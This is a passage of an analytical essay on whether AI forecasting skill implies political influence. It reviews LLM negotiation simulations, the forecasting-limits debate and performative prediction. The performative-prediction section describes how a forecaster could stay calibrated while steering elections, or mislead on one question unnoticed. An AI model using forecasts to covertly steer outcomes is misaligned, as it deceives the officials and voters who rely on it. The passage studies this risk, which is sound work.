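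### Crises, policies and coalitions

Some newer simulations deal with politics directly. Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, gave six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ChatGPT 5.2, the same crisis exercises that groups of American university students had done. In one exercise, players represented countries in a dispute over Greenland. The models picked the same action as the students between 25% and 54% of the time in the first round, and between 16% and 33% in the second, after events had moved on. Each decision offered three to six options, so choosing at random would match the students between 17% and 33% of the time.

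This suggests that a system can't reliably predict human opponents by working out what it would do in their place, at least once a crisis has developed. It doesn't show that the models played badly, because the students' choices weren't necessarily good ones. Solopova and colleagues didn't ask the models to predict the students' choices, and the models might have done better at that task.

*Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tests both forecasting and negotiation. Its system, Policy-Cast, draws on 1,260 AI policies. Language models play the companies and governments that a policy affects, and predict who will benefit and who will be harmed. Le and colleagues grade these predictions from 0 to 1, giving equal weight to benefits and harms.

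Letting the simulated parties talk did not consistently improve scores. On 20 policies, the model Qwen2.5-72B scored about 0.73 before any discussion, the same after 20 rounds of debate, and lower after 20 rounds of targeted messages. On a set of 151 policies, messages raised one model's score by less than 0.02 and lowered another's by 0.01.

Le and colleagues then checked whether the parties were persuading one another. They took 121 cases in which a simulated party had accepted a partner's proposal, restarted that party from the same point and changed only what it was told.

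| What the party received | Adopted the action |
|---|---|
| No proposal | 5.8% |
| The partner's full pitch | 35.5% |
| The action, named as an option | 40.5% |

In Dahl's terms, the pitch had a large influence, with an M of about 0.30. But naming the option without giving any reasons did at least as well, and the difference of five percentage points between the two could be chance. So the influence came from putting the action on the agenda, which depends more on access to the party than on insight into what it wants.

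The replay is limited because it included only proposals that the party had already accepted. Arguments might matter more for proposals that a party is inclined to reject. The parties were also copies of DeepSeek-V3, an older model, and a real trade ministry usually knows its main options before a lobbyist mentions them.

Policy-Cast also allows a small version of Cronbach and Meehl's coaching test, to see whether a system with better forecasts also negotiates better. Further training raised the average score of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, from 0.61 to 0.69 when it predicted how policies would affect named organisations. When simulated organisations proposed partnerships, 18 of the original model's 74 proposals went to a partner that had also chosen the proposer, compared with 14 of 74 for a trained version. This doesn't suggest that better forecasts led to better bargaining, though the difference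 is small enough to be chance and choosing each other is only a crude sign of successful negotiation.

The simulated alliances also depended heavily on instructions. In a simulation of American controls on chip exports, none of the 77 coalitions that formed included both American and Chinese parties. When the researchers asked the parties to include a partner from the opposing side, 37 of 72 coalitions did.

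Research on actual coalition talks has mostly studied prediction and bargaining separately. *Digital Pantheon* (Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel, 2026) surveys earlier work, including a system that predicted legislators' recorded votes with 91.8% accuracy but never bargained. Other systems negotiate competently, though mostly over commercial deals.

Van Mulders and colleagues simulated the talks that followed the 2019 election in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. They trained a model on each party's manifesto and had the models negotiate 22 policy areas over four rounds. They measured each party's influence by tracing each clause of the final agreement back to a manifesto. The nationalist N-VA, the largest party, ranked first on this measure in all three runs.

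The setup favoured the N-VA, so its success doesn't show that its model was the best negotiator. The program that drafted the agreement was a copy of the N-VA's model with instructions to act as a neutral broker. The researchers also gave this broker each party's Banzhaf index of voting power. In early tests with the same manifestos but a broker that had no party training, the drafts favoured moderate parties instead.

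### What the games leave out

All of these games give an AI system access that it doesn't have to earn. In Diplomacy, every player starts with armies and can write to any other player, and in MindGames the target has to stay and listen. A real party leader may refuse to talk to the system. The target in MindGames also hears from only one persuader.

The rules and goals of a game are fixed and known in advance. In politics, a prime minister can create a new ministry to placate a rival, write a promise into law so that breaking it is harder, or change when the vote takes place. Betrayal also has longer-lasting consequences in politics. A Diplomacy player can start the next game against strangers, but a party leader who cheats a coalition partner in March may need the same people's votes in October.

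Newer models have closed only some of the gaps. Ordinary language models can now play Diplomacy, which required a specially built system in 2022, although Duffy and colleagues tested them against small models instead of experienced people. In Kenneth Payne's 2026 simulation of a nuclear crisis, summarised by Solopova and colleagues, leading models played opposing leaders. The models sent signals that didn't match their later actions and reasoned about what the other side believed. Their play was sophisticated, but it doesn't show how accurate their predictions were or whether accuracy helped them.

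On the hidden version of MindGames, o3 did no better than o1-preview. Much stronger models have come out since o3, and they may well do better. A developer could also train a model for the task, since software can generate thousands of new games and the program's choice immediately shows who has won. Success after such training would be weaker evidence of political skill, because a developer could not give a model that much practice with real ministers.

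## What greater accuracy would gain

Even an AI system that can foresee the effects of its actions, persuade people and outmanoeuvre them might gain little influence compared with what money, office, access and legitimacy provide. The argument from forecasting to influence therefore needs a last premise, that the gain is large. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI will gain power in this way, and use forecasting as one of their examples.

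In their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that what matters about AI is power rather than intelligence, and they define power as the ability to modify one's environment. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, thanks to better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor count AI among those tools, so they compare AI systems with people who use AI.

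"AI as Normal Technology" argues that computers dominate chess because it rewards speed, and that few important real-world tasks do. At many other tasks, including political forecasting and persuading people to act against their own interest, it argues that people are already close to the limit set by chance, which it calls "irreducible error". It therefore predicts that AI will do little better at these two tasks than trained people, especially teams of people with simple software.

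Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will probably keep improving. In addition to relying on this limit, they want to keep capable systems from gaining power, for instance by giving each one only the access its task requires. If that works, AI will have little power even if it forecasts far better than people. Otherwise, a system could gain power through the access people give it, even if it never forecasts better than they do.

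### Whether people are near the limit

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the AI Futures Project agreed that some error is irreducible but saw no reason to place the limit at the human level. It argued that someone writing in 1980 would have placed the limit at professional pundits, in 2010 at individual superforecasters, and in 2020 at teams of superforecasters. Evolution did not select humans for forecasting accuracy, so it would be a coincidence if they had reached the best possible Brier score. But the group conceded that Narayanan and Kapoor chose their example well, and that there may be little room for improvement.

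This history shows that people have placed the limit too low before, but it doesn't show how much accuracy can still improve. *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024) argues that nobody can know, because error is irreducible only relative to the information a forecaster has. A forecaster who reads only newspapers may be unable to do better than 50% on how a wavering member of parliament will vote, while the party whip who spoke to her this morning may be nearly certain. Access to people can therefore raise the limit on accuracy, and the whip forecasts well because his position gives him that access.

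More information would not always help. *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (2016) points out that if social events are more like die rolls than the return of a comet, even a perfect forecaster will often be wrong about individual outcomes.

Daniel Reeves takes this view in *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* (AGI Friday, 2026). He thinks most things people want to predict are about as chaotic as next month's weather, and expects AI to become only slightly better than the best human forecasters. In 2010 he and his colleagues compared prediction markets with simple statistical models. The markets' typical error was only 3% smaller than the models' for sports results and 6% smaller for films' box office receipts.

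Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026) that sports leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched, which leaves forecasters little to predict. The sports markets' Brier scores were only 0.04 better than answering 50% to every question, while those of Metaculus's professional forecasters were 0.13 better. This shows that skill counts for more on Metaculus than in sport, although some of the 0.13 comes from easy questions. It doesn't show how much anyone could improve on the professionals.

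Wilson and the Forecasting Research Institute put AI systems' current scores about level with those of skilled people, a result that fits both views. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) describes both of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions as already being falsified. Its evidence on forecasting was a projection that AI would match skilled people by mid-2027. AI reached that level sooner, but Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that it would not clearly outperform skilled people, and so far it hasn't.

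Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion is also unresolved. AI systems have outperformed elite debaters, but the prediction is about persuading people to act against their own interest, and signing a petition or giving away part of a £1 bonus is a small sacrifice. They raised the same objection to an earlier test in which people could donate a £20 bonus to charity. They also say it is unclear how much allowance to make for people's limited patience, which matters because the AI systems' lead over the debaters came mostly from writing more and faster.

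### What a plateau would show

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander calls forecasting a "great test case" for Narayanan and Kapoor's general view. If AI forecasters level off at about the level of the best human forecasters, he thinks there may be something special about the human level, and Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about persuasion and research too. If AI forecasters keep improving, he expects AI to surpass people in other skills as well. In July 2026 he expected a fairly clear answer within a year and a decisive one within two. He puts the chance of continued improvement at about 70%.

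Reeves agrees that forecasting ability may level off but thinks this would provide almost no evidence about other abilities. He compares treating it as evidence to predicting that superintelligence will not matter because AI can't beat people at Candy Land, a children's board game that involves no skill. He expects AI to far surpass people at most things, though he tentatively accepts persuasion as a fair test.

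Which of them is right depends on why forecasting accuracy levels off. If the remaining error comes from chance in the events, as Reeves thinks, we can't infer from it how well AI could argue or negotiate. If forecasters lack information, the same lack might also limit negotiators, though they can ask the other side questions. Only a weakness in the models' reasoning would be likely to limit many skills at once. Researchers could begin to separate these explanations by giving the same models private information, such as what members of parliament have told their whips, and checking whether the forecasts improve.

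Even if chance caused the limit on forecasting accuracy, that limit would not limit influence. Suppose a party meeting backs whichever side gets more support from the first three speakers, and each speaker is equally likely to take either side. Before the meeting, the best possible forecast gives each side a 50% chance. If the chairman gives one of the three places to a known supporter of one side, that side's chance rises to 75%. If he gives two places to known supporters, it is certain to win. He has to control who speaks first and have supporters he can rely on, but he doesn't have to predict what anyone else will say.

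*Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) describes an experiment with a similar pattern. When participants could influence one another, members of the same party agreed more, but the side they settled on depended heavily on the first ten participants. This made the result harder to predict, but it could also make it easier to steer for anyone who can choose who speaks first, although the paper cautions that polarisation may be neither predictable nor controllable. Sensitivity to small changes only helps someone who knows how a change will affect the outcome. The chairman knows this, but nobody knows which small disturbance would bring rain next month.

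### What a few points are worth

Alexander has made three rough estimates of how accurate an AI forecaster could become, on a scale where professional forecasters score 35 and perfect forecasts score 100. He puts the limit at 56 if AI improves on the best people by as much as prediction markets improved on simple statistics. His estimate rises to 65 if AI improves on them by as much as Samotsvety, a leading forecasting team, improved on ordinary superforecasters, and to 85 if people are as far from the limit in forecasting as they are in chess.

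Alexander then imagines a prediction market that gives 50% to an event that will happen. On average, the three AI forecasters would give it 54%, 56% and 62%. He calls some of this "napkin-math", says he relied partly on AI for it, and accepts that the true figures could be very different.

The value of a few extra points depends on the decision. Suppose a member of parliament is considering whether to back a challenger for her party's leadership. Backing him costs her 40 in favours and goodwill, and gains her 100 if he wins, perhaps because he makes her a minister. Her support doesn't affect the result. If his chance of winning is p, she can expect to gain

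100p − 40

so she should back him if his chance is above 40%. A better forecast that moves his chance from 50% to 54% changes nothing, because she would back him anyway. If it moves his chance from 38% to 42%, she backs him instead of staying out, and gains 2 on average.

But Alexander's 54% is an average over events that happen, and the forecaster doesn't know in advance which events will happen. The forecaster can't add four points to every market price without becoming badly calibrated. It might instead give 64% to half of the challengers whom the market puts at 50%, and 36% to the other half. Of those who win, 64% come from the first group, so the average forecast for winners is 0.64 × 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.36, or about 54%.

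The member would then back the challengers with a 64% chance, for an expected gain of 24 each, and stay out of the contests where the chance is 36%. Her average gain across all the contests is 12, compared with 10 if she relies on the market's 50% estimate and backs every challenger. The same calculation works for the other estimates.

| Forecaster | Forecasts when the market says 50% | Average for events that happen | Member's average gain |
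|---|---|---|---|
| Market alone | 50% | 50% | 10 |
| Alexander's lowest estimate | 64% or 36% | 54% | 12 |
| His middle estimate | 67% or 33% | 56% | 13.5 |
| His highest estimate | 74% or 26% | 62% | 17 |
| Perfect foresight | 100% or 0% | 100% | 30 |

A member with twice the favours to spend could back challengers in two such contests and gain 20 without any help from AI. In this example, doubling her resources is worth more than any of Alexander's three forecasters, though less than perfect foresight. When the decision is close, a forecaster can be worth more than doubled resources. If the market puts a challenger at 40%, backing one or two like him gains her nothing on average, but a forecaster that moved the 40% by 14 points in either direction would gain her 7.

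She has also not yet gained influence. Like Dahl's chameleon, she only finds out who will win and joins them. The ministry she gets as a reward would bring influence, so the value of her foresight depends on what the winners can give her.

Alexander expects a forecaster this good to also be better at designing policies and noticing dangers nobody has thought to ask about. Those abilities might be worth more than a few points of accuracy, but forecasting scores don't measure them.

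### Trading profits

Accurate forecasts could also earn money, which can pay for influence. Alexander asked the start-up founder whose AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi whether he could do the same in another seven months and reach $200 billion. The founder said no, because his AI had already taken the easy money on Kalshi and other people's AIs were beginning to compete for what was left.

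According to Astral Codex Ten, a bettor who finds a mispriced market can put in only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. Suppose an AI correctly estimates that an event has a 64% chance of happening, when a bet that pays a dollar costs 50 cents. Each dollar it bets returns $1.28 on average, so a $3,000 bet earns an average profit of $840. The AI would need about 2,400 such bets to make $2 million, and about 240 million to make $200 billion.

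Trading profits don't necessarily come from foresight either. In The Transcript Desk's *AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), FutureSearch's chief executive, Dan Schwarz, says most of the AIs making money on Polymarket do so by offering to both buy and sell, exploiting price differences, or reacting to news first, rather than by trying to predict the future better. He describes a hedge fund that tried to trade on Bitcoin's volatility in the first 300 seconds after a news story broke. FutureSearch does bet on its forecasts, but Schwarz says its profits vary too widely to prove much.

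The stock market can absorb far larger sums. Another founder told Alexander that his company was beating it by 25%. If that were a yearly figure and it lasted, a fund with $1 billion would gain an extra $250 million a year, while someone with $1,000 would gain an extra $250. The gain depends on how much money the trader already has, and the advantage shrinks as rivals get similar systems. The profits belong to whoever owns the account, so they add to that person's influence unless the AI system can decide how to spend them.

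### Advice to officials

An AI system needs no money of its own to influence politics if officials rely on its forecasts. The British government already consults human forecasters. Schwarz notes that OpenAI hired superforecasters to assess the release of GPT-4 and that Google DeepMind later hired some to look at Gemini.

The evidence that governments rely on AI forecasts is indirect. The AI Futures Project cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week, and $800 million in contracts that the US Defense Department signed with four AI companies in 2025. It also mentions the suspicion, which the government denied, that AI had helped design President Trump's tariffs that year. The suspicion arose because four popular models gave the same odd formula when people asked them how to set tariffs. None of this shows that a forecast changed a decision, since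 officials may be using AI for other tasks, such as shortening memos.

AI forecasts have begun to appear in public assessments of politics. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) lists predictions from three AI systems alongside those of experts and the Metaculus community. Bright Line Watch is a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, so officials and journalists may well see the forecasts, but seeing them is very different from acting on them.

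Many people who could benefit from a forecaster don't know what to ask it. In late 2023, Schwarz showed an early version of FutureSearch's system to dozens of people, including middle and senior managers. They made decisions every day that depended on future events, but they struggled to think of anything to forecast.

An official who knows what to ask may still get a poor answer about people's motives. FutureSearch compared its own system with a research agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and Schwarz says the agent still struggled to model human dynamics. For example, when asked whether a bill will pass, a human forecaster might see that a president needs it to save face before a conference, which the model misses completely.

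The better forecaster is also hard to recognise from experience. A forecaster as good as Alexander's lowest estimate would need about 190 questions with a market probability of 50% before its expected lead over the market reached twice the standard error. A minister who made ten decisions a year, each depending on one such question, would need 19 years, so she would have to rely on a tournament record or on the system's reputation.

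Alexander suggests that AI forecasters may earn such a reputation more easily than people do. A forecast of 11% can sound falsely precise from a person but natural from a machine. People may also be less inclined to suspect a machine of political bias, and everyone can consult the same well-known system, whereas few can hire a famous forecaster. But he is pessimistic about the near future, because people already repeat claims that a brief conversation with an AI would correct. He thinks trust might grow over many years if AI systems make some very good predictions. In that case, influence through advice would grow much more slowly than accuracy.

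Companies might use forecasts to influence governments directly. The US government blocked Anthropic's model Claude Fable, and Schwarz speculates that the company could have asked an AI how likely an official was to relent within three days if the company wrote a certain letter or weakened the model. He has no evidence that it did. The answers would be interventional predictions, which estimate the effects of an action, so a high tournament score would be little evidence of their accuracy. Any influence gained this way would belong mainly to Anthropic rather than to the AI.

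### Forecasts that change events

Forecasts can also change the outcomes they predict. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative. In their example, a bank considers a borrower risky and charges a high interest rate, which makes the borrower more likely to default. A forecast that a coalition will collapse might likewise lead one of its parties to leave early.

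In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded that economic forecasting was impossible, because any forecast with enough authority would change the economy. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, explain how Herbert Simon, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani answered him in 1954. Suppose the outcome depends on the published forecast without sudden jumps. If we plot the outcome against the forecast, both from 0 to 1, the curve must meet the diagonal at some point, where the forecast equals the outcome it causes.

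However, politics does have sudden jumps. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives the example of a government that orders social distancing if a forecast puts the chance of many Covid cases above 50%. In this simplified example, cases always stay low with distancing and always rise without it. A forecast of 90% therefore leads to few cases and a forecast of 10% leads to many, so no single forecast can be right. A forecaster can solve this problem by predicting many cases without distancing and few cases with it. Both forecasts are correct whatever the government does, but the forecaster may still have decided the policy.

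A forecaster whose predictions affect events can improve its score by predicting the existing situation better, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning, or by changing the situation to fit its predictions better, which they call steering. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, and the same mathematics applies to an election. Suppose a candidate has a 60% chance of winning if a trusted forecaster publishes 50%, and every four points added to the forecast raise her chance by one point because donors prefer to back likely winners.

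| Published forecast | Candidate's chance | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 52.5% | 0.355 |
| 60% | 62.5% | 0.235 |
| 63.3% | 63.3% | 0.232 |
| 70% | 65% | 0.230 |

The forecast of 63.3% is performatively stable, meaning it is the best forecast for the situation it creates. A forecast of 70% is wrong by five points but gets a better score, because publishing it makes the result more certain. Perdomo and colleagues call this forecast performatively optimal. A forecaster who cares only about accuracy would therefore exaggerate the favourite's chances, which helps the favourite.

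A forecaster who wanted the candidate to lose could publish 20% and lower her chance of winning by about 11 percentage points compared with the stable forecast. This would add 0.123 to the expected score for that question, but would raise the average score over 300 questions by only 0.0004, too little for anyone to notice. A forecaster with a good record could therefore still mislead people on the one question it cares about.

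Calibration doesn't rule out steering either. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a forecaster can always find predictions that stay calibrated while they change events. To an observer, such a forecaster would look like "just a great predictor". Calibrated forecasts can also be useless. Suppose a 50% forecast leaves an election a toss-up, while a forecast of 0% or 100% always comes true because donors and activists act on it. A forecaster who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated but explains nothing about who wins. Saying 0% or 100% would make the forecaster right every time, but only by choosing the winners.

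Some experimental evidence suggests that people adapt to an AI's predictions. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), 201 people chose to take one box or two in each of five rounds, and saw the AI's prediction and the result each time. When the AI always predicted that they would take two, its accuracy rose over the rounds because people changed their choices. When it always predicted one, its accuracy stayed about the same. The AI had not learned anything, though its rising accuracy alone could have suggested that it had. The stakes were much lower than in choosing a government, and the effect depended on which prediction the AI made.

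Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a measure of how much a company can change people's behaviour through its predictions:

P = max over f of the average over u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here f is an action the company could take, such as publishing a new set of forecasts, and u is a person. z(u) is what that person does now, and z_f(u) is what they would do if the company took the action. The distance between the two could be a difference in hours of video watched, and E denotes the expected value of that distance. Performative power is the largest average change that any available action could cause.

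Like Dahl's M, this measure compares what people do with what they would otherwise have done, but changes in opposite directions don't cancel out. If a video platform could make half its users watch an extra hour of political videos a week and the other half an hour less, its performative power would be at least one hour, even though average viewing would stay the same. Measuring performative power doesn't require knowing what the company wants.

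The formula doesn't include the accuracy of the company's predictions. Hardt and colleagues prove that a company's performative power limits how much accuracy it can gain by steering people. A company that can barely influence people can do little better than learn from existing data, while a powerful one can also make people more predictable. High accuracy may therefore be partly a result of power. Tournament organisers largely exclude this possibility by choosing questions that forecasters can't affect, but it could matter once governments and voters consult the same systems.

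In their model, a monopoly that can treat each person differently has the most performative power, and competition reduces that power. If two companies offer equally good services and people can switch freely, the companies may have no performative power. Similarly, a government that can consult several equally accurate forecasters can ignore one that tries to steer it. This protection weakens if the forecasters all run on the same underlying model or copy the same market prices, because they may then mislead the government in the same direction.

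## General ability as an explanation, and more direct tests of influence

In the weakest version of the claim about forecasting and influence, a forecasting score indicates general ability, and general ability also brings influence. This version could be true even if forecasts don't help a model argue or bargain.

### Forecasting and other benchmarks

The research group Epoch AI combines each model's scores on many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The November 2026 version of *ForecastBench-Sim* compared this index with three forecasting leaderboards. One of them, Prophet Arena, uses questions from the prediction market Kalshi.

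| Leaderboard | Models compared | Rank correlation with the index |
|---|---|---|
| FutureEval | 18 | 0.89 |
| Prophet Arena | 9 | 0.74 |
| ForecastBench | 17 | 0.62 |

Forecasting accuracy therefore rises with general benchmark scores. ForecastBench's correlation seems to be lower largely because it had no scores for six of the eight most capable models. On the 14 models that both benchmarks covered, the correlation was 0.73 for ForecastBench and 0.80 for FutureEval. Earlier, *ForecastBench* (2024) found a similar correlation of 0.68 between models' accuracy and their Chatbot Arena ratings.

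Most benchmarks are correlated with one another in this way. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks in a set of 17. Pairs from different categories were almost as strongly correlated (0.68) as pairs from the same category (0.79). Psychologists have known since 1904 that people's scores on different mental tests also rise together. They summarise the pattern with a "general factor", the one number per person that best reproduces all the scores. This factor typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation among people, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026). The figure for AI models is often higher. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) put it at 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks.

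Epoch AI points out that part of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones, which differ on almost any task. Krakauer split models by release date and found that the general factor explained 92% of the variation on four benchmarks among eight models from 2023 and early 2024. It explained 64% among four models released from September 2024 on, when developers began to specialise in step-by-step reasoning. Four models are too few to establish a decline, but one would expect a decline if developers had started to improve some skills faster than others.

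Krakauer also distinguishes a general factor that only summarises scores from one that causes them. Developers train their models on overlapping internet text and try to raise all the well-known scores at once, which could produce a general factor even if the models had no single underlying ability. The distinction matters for influence because the benchmarks behind these figures mostly test things like mathematics, coding and knowledge. If one ability causes the scores, it may well help with persuasion too, but if the factor only summarises what developers choose to work on, the pattern need not extend to skills they neglect.

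A more capable model doesn't always forecast better, either. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) studied quantities that grow faster and faster and may then suddenly fall, such as measles cases in an epidemic. They asked models for a range of possible values instead of a yes-or-no probability. The correlation between accuracy and the Epoch index was −0.41 at 20 weeks ahead, because the more capable models extended the growth too far. In a strategy game, the correlation was −0.42 at the longest horizon, although the same models' accuracy on yes-or-no questions about the game rose with the index. *ForecastBench-Sim* later found a positive correlation of 0.59 when it asked for ranges in other runs of the same game, so the reversal depends on the questions and models. A protest movement that doubles every week until the government gives in would follow the same pattern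 as an epidemic, but Merrill and colleagues did not test any political cases.

### Holding general ability constant

Suppose that, across many models, general ability correlates at 0.9 with forecasting accuracy and at 0.7 with persuasiveness. The 0.9 is close to the FutureEval figure, and the 0.7 is invented. If general ability is the only link between the two skills, they will correlate at 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. A researcher who had only the forecasting and persuasion scores might take this as strong evidence that foresight makes models persuasive.

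To check, the researcher can calculate a partial correlation, which estimates how closely two scores would agree among models of equal general ability:

partial correlation = (r_FP − r_FG × r_PG) / √((1 − r_FG²)(1 − r_PG²))

F is forecasting, P is persuasion, G is general ability, and each r is the correlation between two of them. With the figures above, the numerator is 0.63 − 0.63, so the partial correlation is zero. Among equally capable models, better forecasters would be no more persuasive than the others. The partial correlation would be 0.22 if forecasting and persuasion correlated at 0.70, and −0.42 if they correlated at 0.50. In the second case, better forecasters would be less persuasive than equally capable models that forecast less well, even though a correlation of 0.50 looks like evidence of a link.

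*ForecastBench-Sim* tested 24 models on forecasting events in a city simulation, a strategy game and a simulated epidemic. The models' scores in the three settings correlated at between 0.68 and 0.82. With the Epoch index held constant, the correlations fell to between 0.14 and 0.43, and none was distinguishable from zero. All three settings tested forecasting, so these remaining correlations would probably be higher if a separate forecasting skill contributed much to the scores.

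The epidemic also allows a rough comparison of passive and interventional prediction. Models estimated future infections with no vaccine and, separately, after a vaccination campaign that began the next day. Models that ranked high on one task tended to rank high on the other, with a correlation of 0.60. Controlling for the index, which had correlations of 0.75 and 0.67 with the two tasks, reduces this to about 0.20, so general ability accounts for most of the agreement.

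Partial correlations can mislead when the measure of general ability is noisy. If 10% of the variation in the index were random, its correlations with forecasting and persuasion in the invented example would drop to about 0.85 and 0.66. The partial correlation would then be 0.16 instead of zero, and a researcher could mistake the noise for a link between forecasting and persuasion. Small samples are a bigger problem. Detecting a true partial correlation of 0.22 four times out of five would require about 150 models, and models from the same company are too alike to count as fully separate cases.

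### Using forecasting as a warning

A score can be a useful warning even if it has no causal connection to the danger. With a correlation of 0.63, a model two standard deviations above average in forecasting would on average be about 1.3 standard deviations above average in persuasion. A developer who saw a new model rise sharply on a forecasting leaderboard would have good reason to test its persuasiveness.

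In the invented example, though, the general index would give a slightly better warning, and adding the forecasting score to it would not improve that warning. But live forecasting questions can protect against leaked answers, unlike a published mathematics benchmark.

Forecasting scores become a less reliable warning of persuasive ability if developers train one skill without the other. *ForecastBench-Sim* suggests training models on simulated worlds, where developers can generate any number of new questions and score the answers immediately. Nobody has yet shown that such training improves real forecasts. If it does, a model could score higher without becoming more persuasive, which would set off a false alarm. Missing a persuasive model because its forecasting score is mediocre would be worse. This could happen because post-training has already made models much more persuasive, and a developer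 could use it on a model that forecasts poorly. A regulator who ordered extra tests for every model above some forecasting score would also give developers a reason to keep their scores just below it.

### Convergent and discriminant validity

A test has convergent validity if it agrees with other tests of the same thing, and discriminant validity if it agrees less with tests of different things. A new test of persuasiveness that ranked models exactly as a reading test does would lack discriminant validity, no matter how well it matched older persuasion tests.

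In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed checking both at once by measuring each of several traits with several methods and putting all the correlations into one matrix. Using several methods matters because scores on two tests can correlate just because the tests share a format, as scores on two questionnaires might if some people tick "agree" to everything. The table shows invented correlations for forecasting and persuasion, each tested once in a simulation and once in the real world, under three explanations.

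| Pair of tests | Two separate skills | One general ability | Mostly the setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting, simulated and real | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| Persuasion, simulated and real | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Forecasting and persuasion, both simulated | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Forecasting and persuasion, both real | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| One skill simulated, the other real | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.15 |

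*Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025), an ergonomics paper, sets out Campbell and Fiske's rules for reading such a matrix. Scores for the same trait measured by different methods should correlate more strongly than scores for different traits, even when the different traits are measured by the same method. Only the "two separate skills" column clearly meets this standard.

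AI benchmarks often fail this check. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that tests of knowledge agreed with tests of reasoning about as well as tests of reasoning agreed with one another. Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared answer format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. The study didn't first remove the effect of general ability, which may have hidden finer distinctions. However, models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at accepting harmless ones that sounded harmful. AI benchmarks can therefore show discriminant validity, at least where improving at one skill makes a model worse at another.

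### A study of four skills

Researchers could use Campbell and Fiske's method to test whether forecasting accuracy measures a model's capacity for political influence. They would measure four skills in the same models in two settings.

| Skill | Simulated setting | Real setting |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Events in a strategy game | Live political questions, without market prices |
| Interventional prediction | Replays of the game with and without a change | Unpublished results of randomised trials |
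| Persuasion | Programmed targets with hidden preferences | Conversations with randomly assigned adults |
| Bargaining | Programmed coalition partners | Paid people with private goals |

MindGames, which records in one game what a persuader asks and whether it wins, could supply the programmed targets. In each task, every model would need the same time, reply length, tools and instructions, because these have greatly changed results in earlier experiments. The researchers would also record a general ability index that excludes the eight tests, and scores in mathematics and programming for comparison.

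Suppose forecasting scores correlated with persuasion and bargaining scores almost as strongly as the persuasion and bargaining scores correlated across settings, and that this held among models released within the same few months. That would support using a forecasting leaderboard to rank systems by influence, at least for the kinds of people and decisions in the study, even if general ability explained the correlation.

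If foresight is itself a component of influence, forecasting accuracy and influence should still be positively correlated after researchers control for general ability, and the correlation should be larger for interventional prediction than for passive prediction. Researchers could test this more directly by giving the same negotiating model accurate forecasts in a randomly chosen half of its games and poor forecasts in the other half. If it won more with the accurate forecasts, general ability couldn't be the reason, because the model would be the same in both halves.

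Limited forecasting ability implies limited influence only if AI systems that forecast no better than skilled people also can't persuade or bargain far better than they do. A single well-measured counterexample in persuasion or bargaining would refute the inference for that task, even if forecasting and influence were highly correlated overall.

If general ability is the whole explanation, all eight scores should rise together, the partial correlations should be close to zero, and a mathematics score should predict persuasion as well as a forecasting score does. If the test method influences the scores, simulated tests should correlate strongly with each other but weakly with real tests of the same skill. In that case, success with programmed politicians would be a poor predictor of success with real ones.

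The persuasion tests would cost the most. The second experiment by Chen and colleagues used 6,157 people to test four models, so testing 40 models would take about 62,000. Even then, the measurements might be too imprecise. In their first experiment, the four models' effects on views about college tuition fees spanned only 3.6 percentage points, and each estimate had a standard error of at least 1.3 points. Even with perfect measurement, a study of 40 models would detect a partial correlation of about 0.44 four times out of five, and it would often miss smaller ones.

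### What researchers and developers test today

Very little published research tests AI systems on anything close to government decisions. In *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, Pozniak and Sania (2026) screened 79,954 records from 2018 to April 2026, mostly titles and abstracts, and found 12 papers that evaluated AI systems for foreign policy. Seven of these used stand-ins, such as the games Diplomacy and Civilization. The other five cover topics such as escalation in war games and bias over disputed territories, and none of their titles mentions influence over another government.

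The true number is probably higher than 12. Pozniak and Sania checked 500 of the records their keyword search had excluded and found no relevant papers. If those 500 were a random sample, the result is still compatible with up to 0.6% of the excluded records being relevant, or about 470 papers. Governments may also have classified tests. But even several hundred papers would be few for a subject this important.

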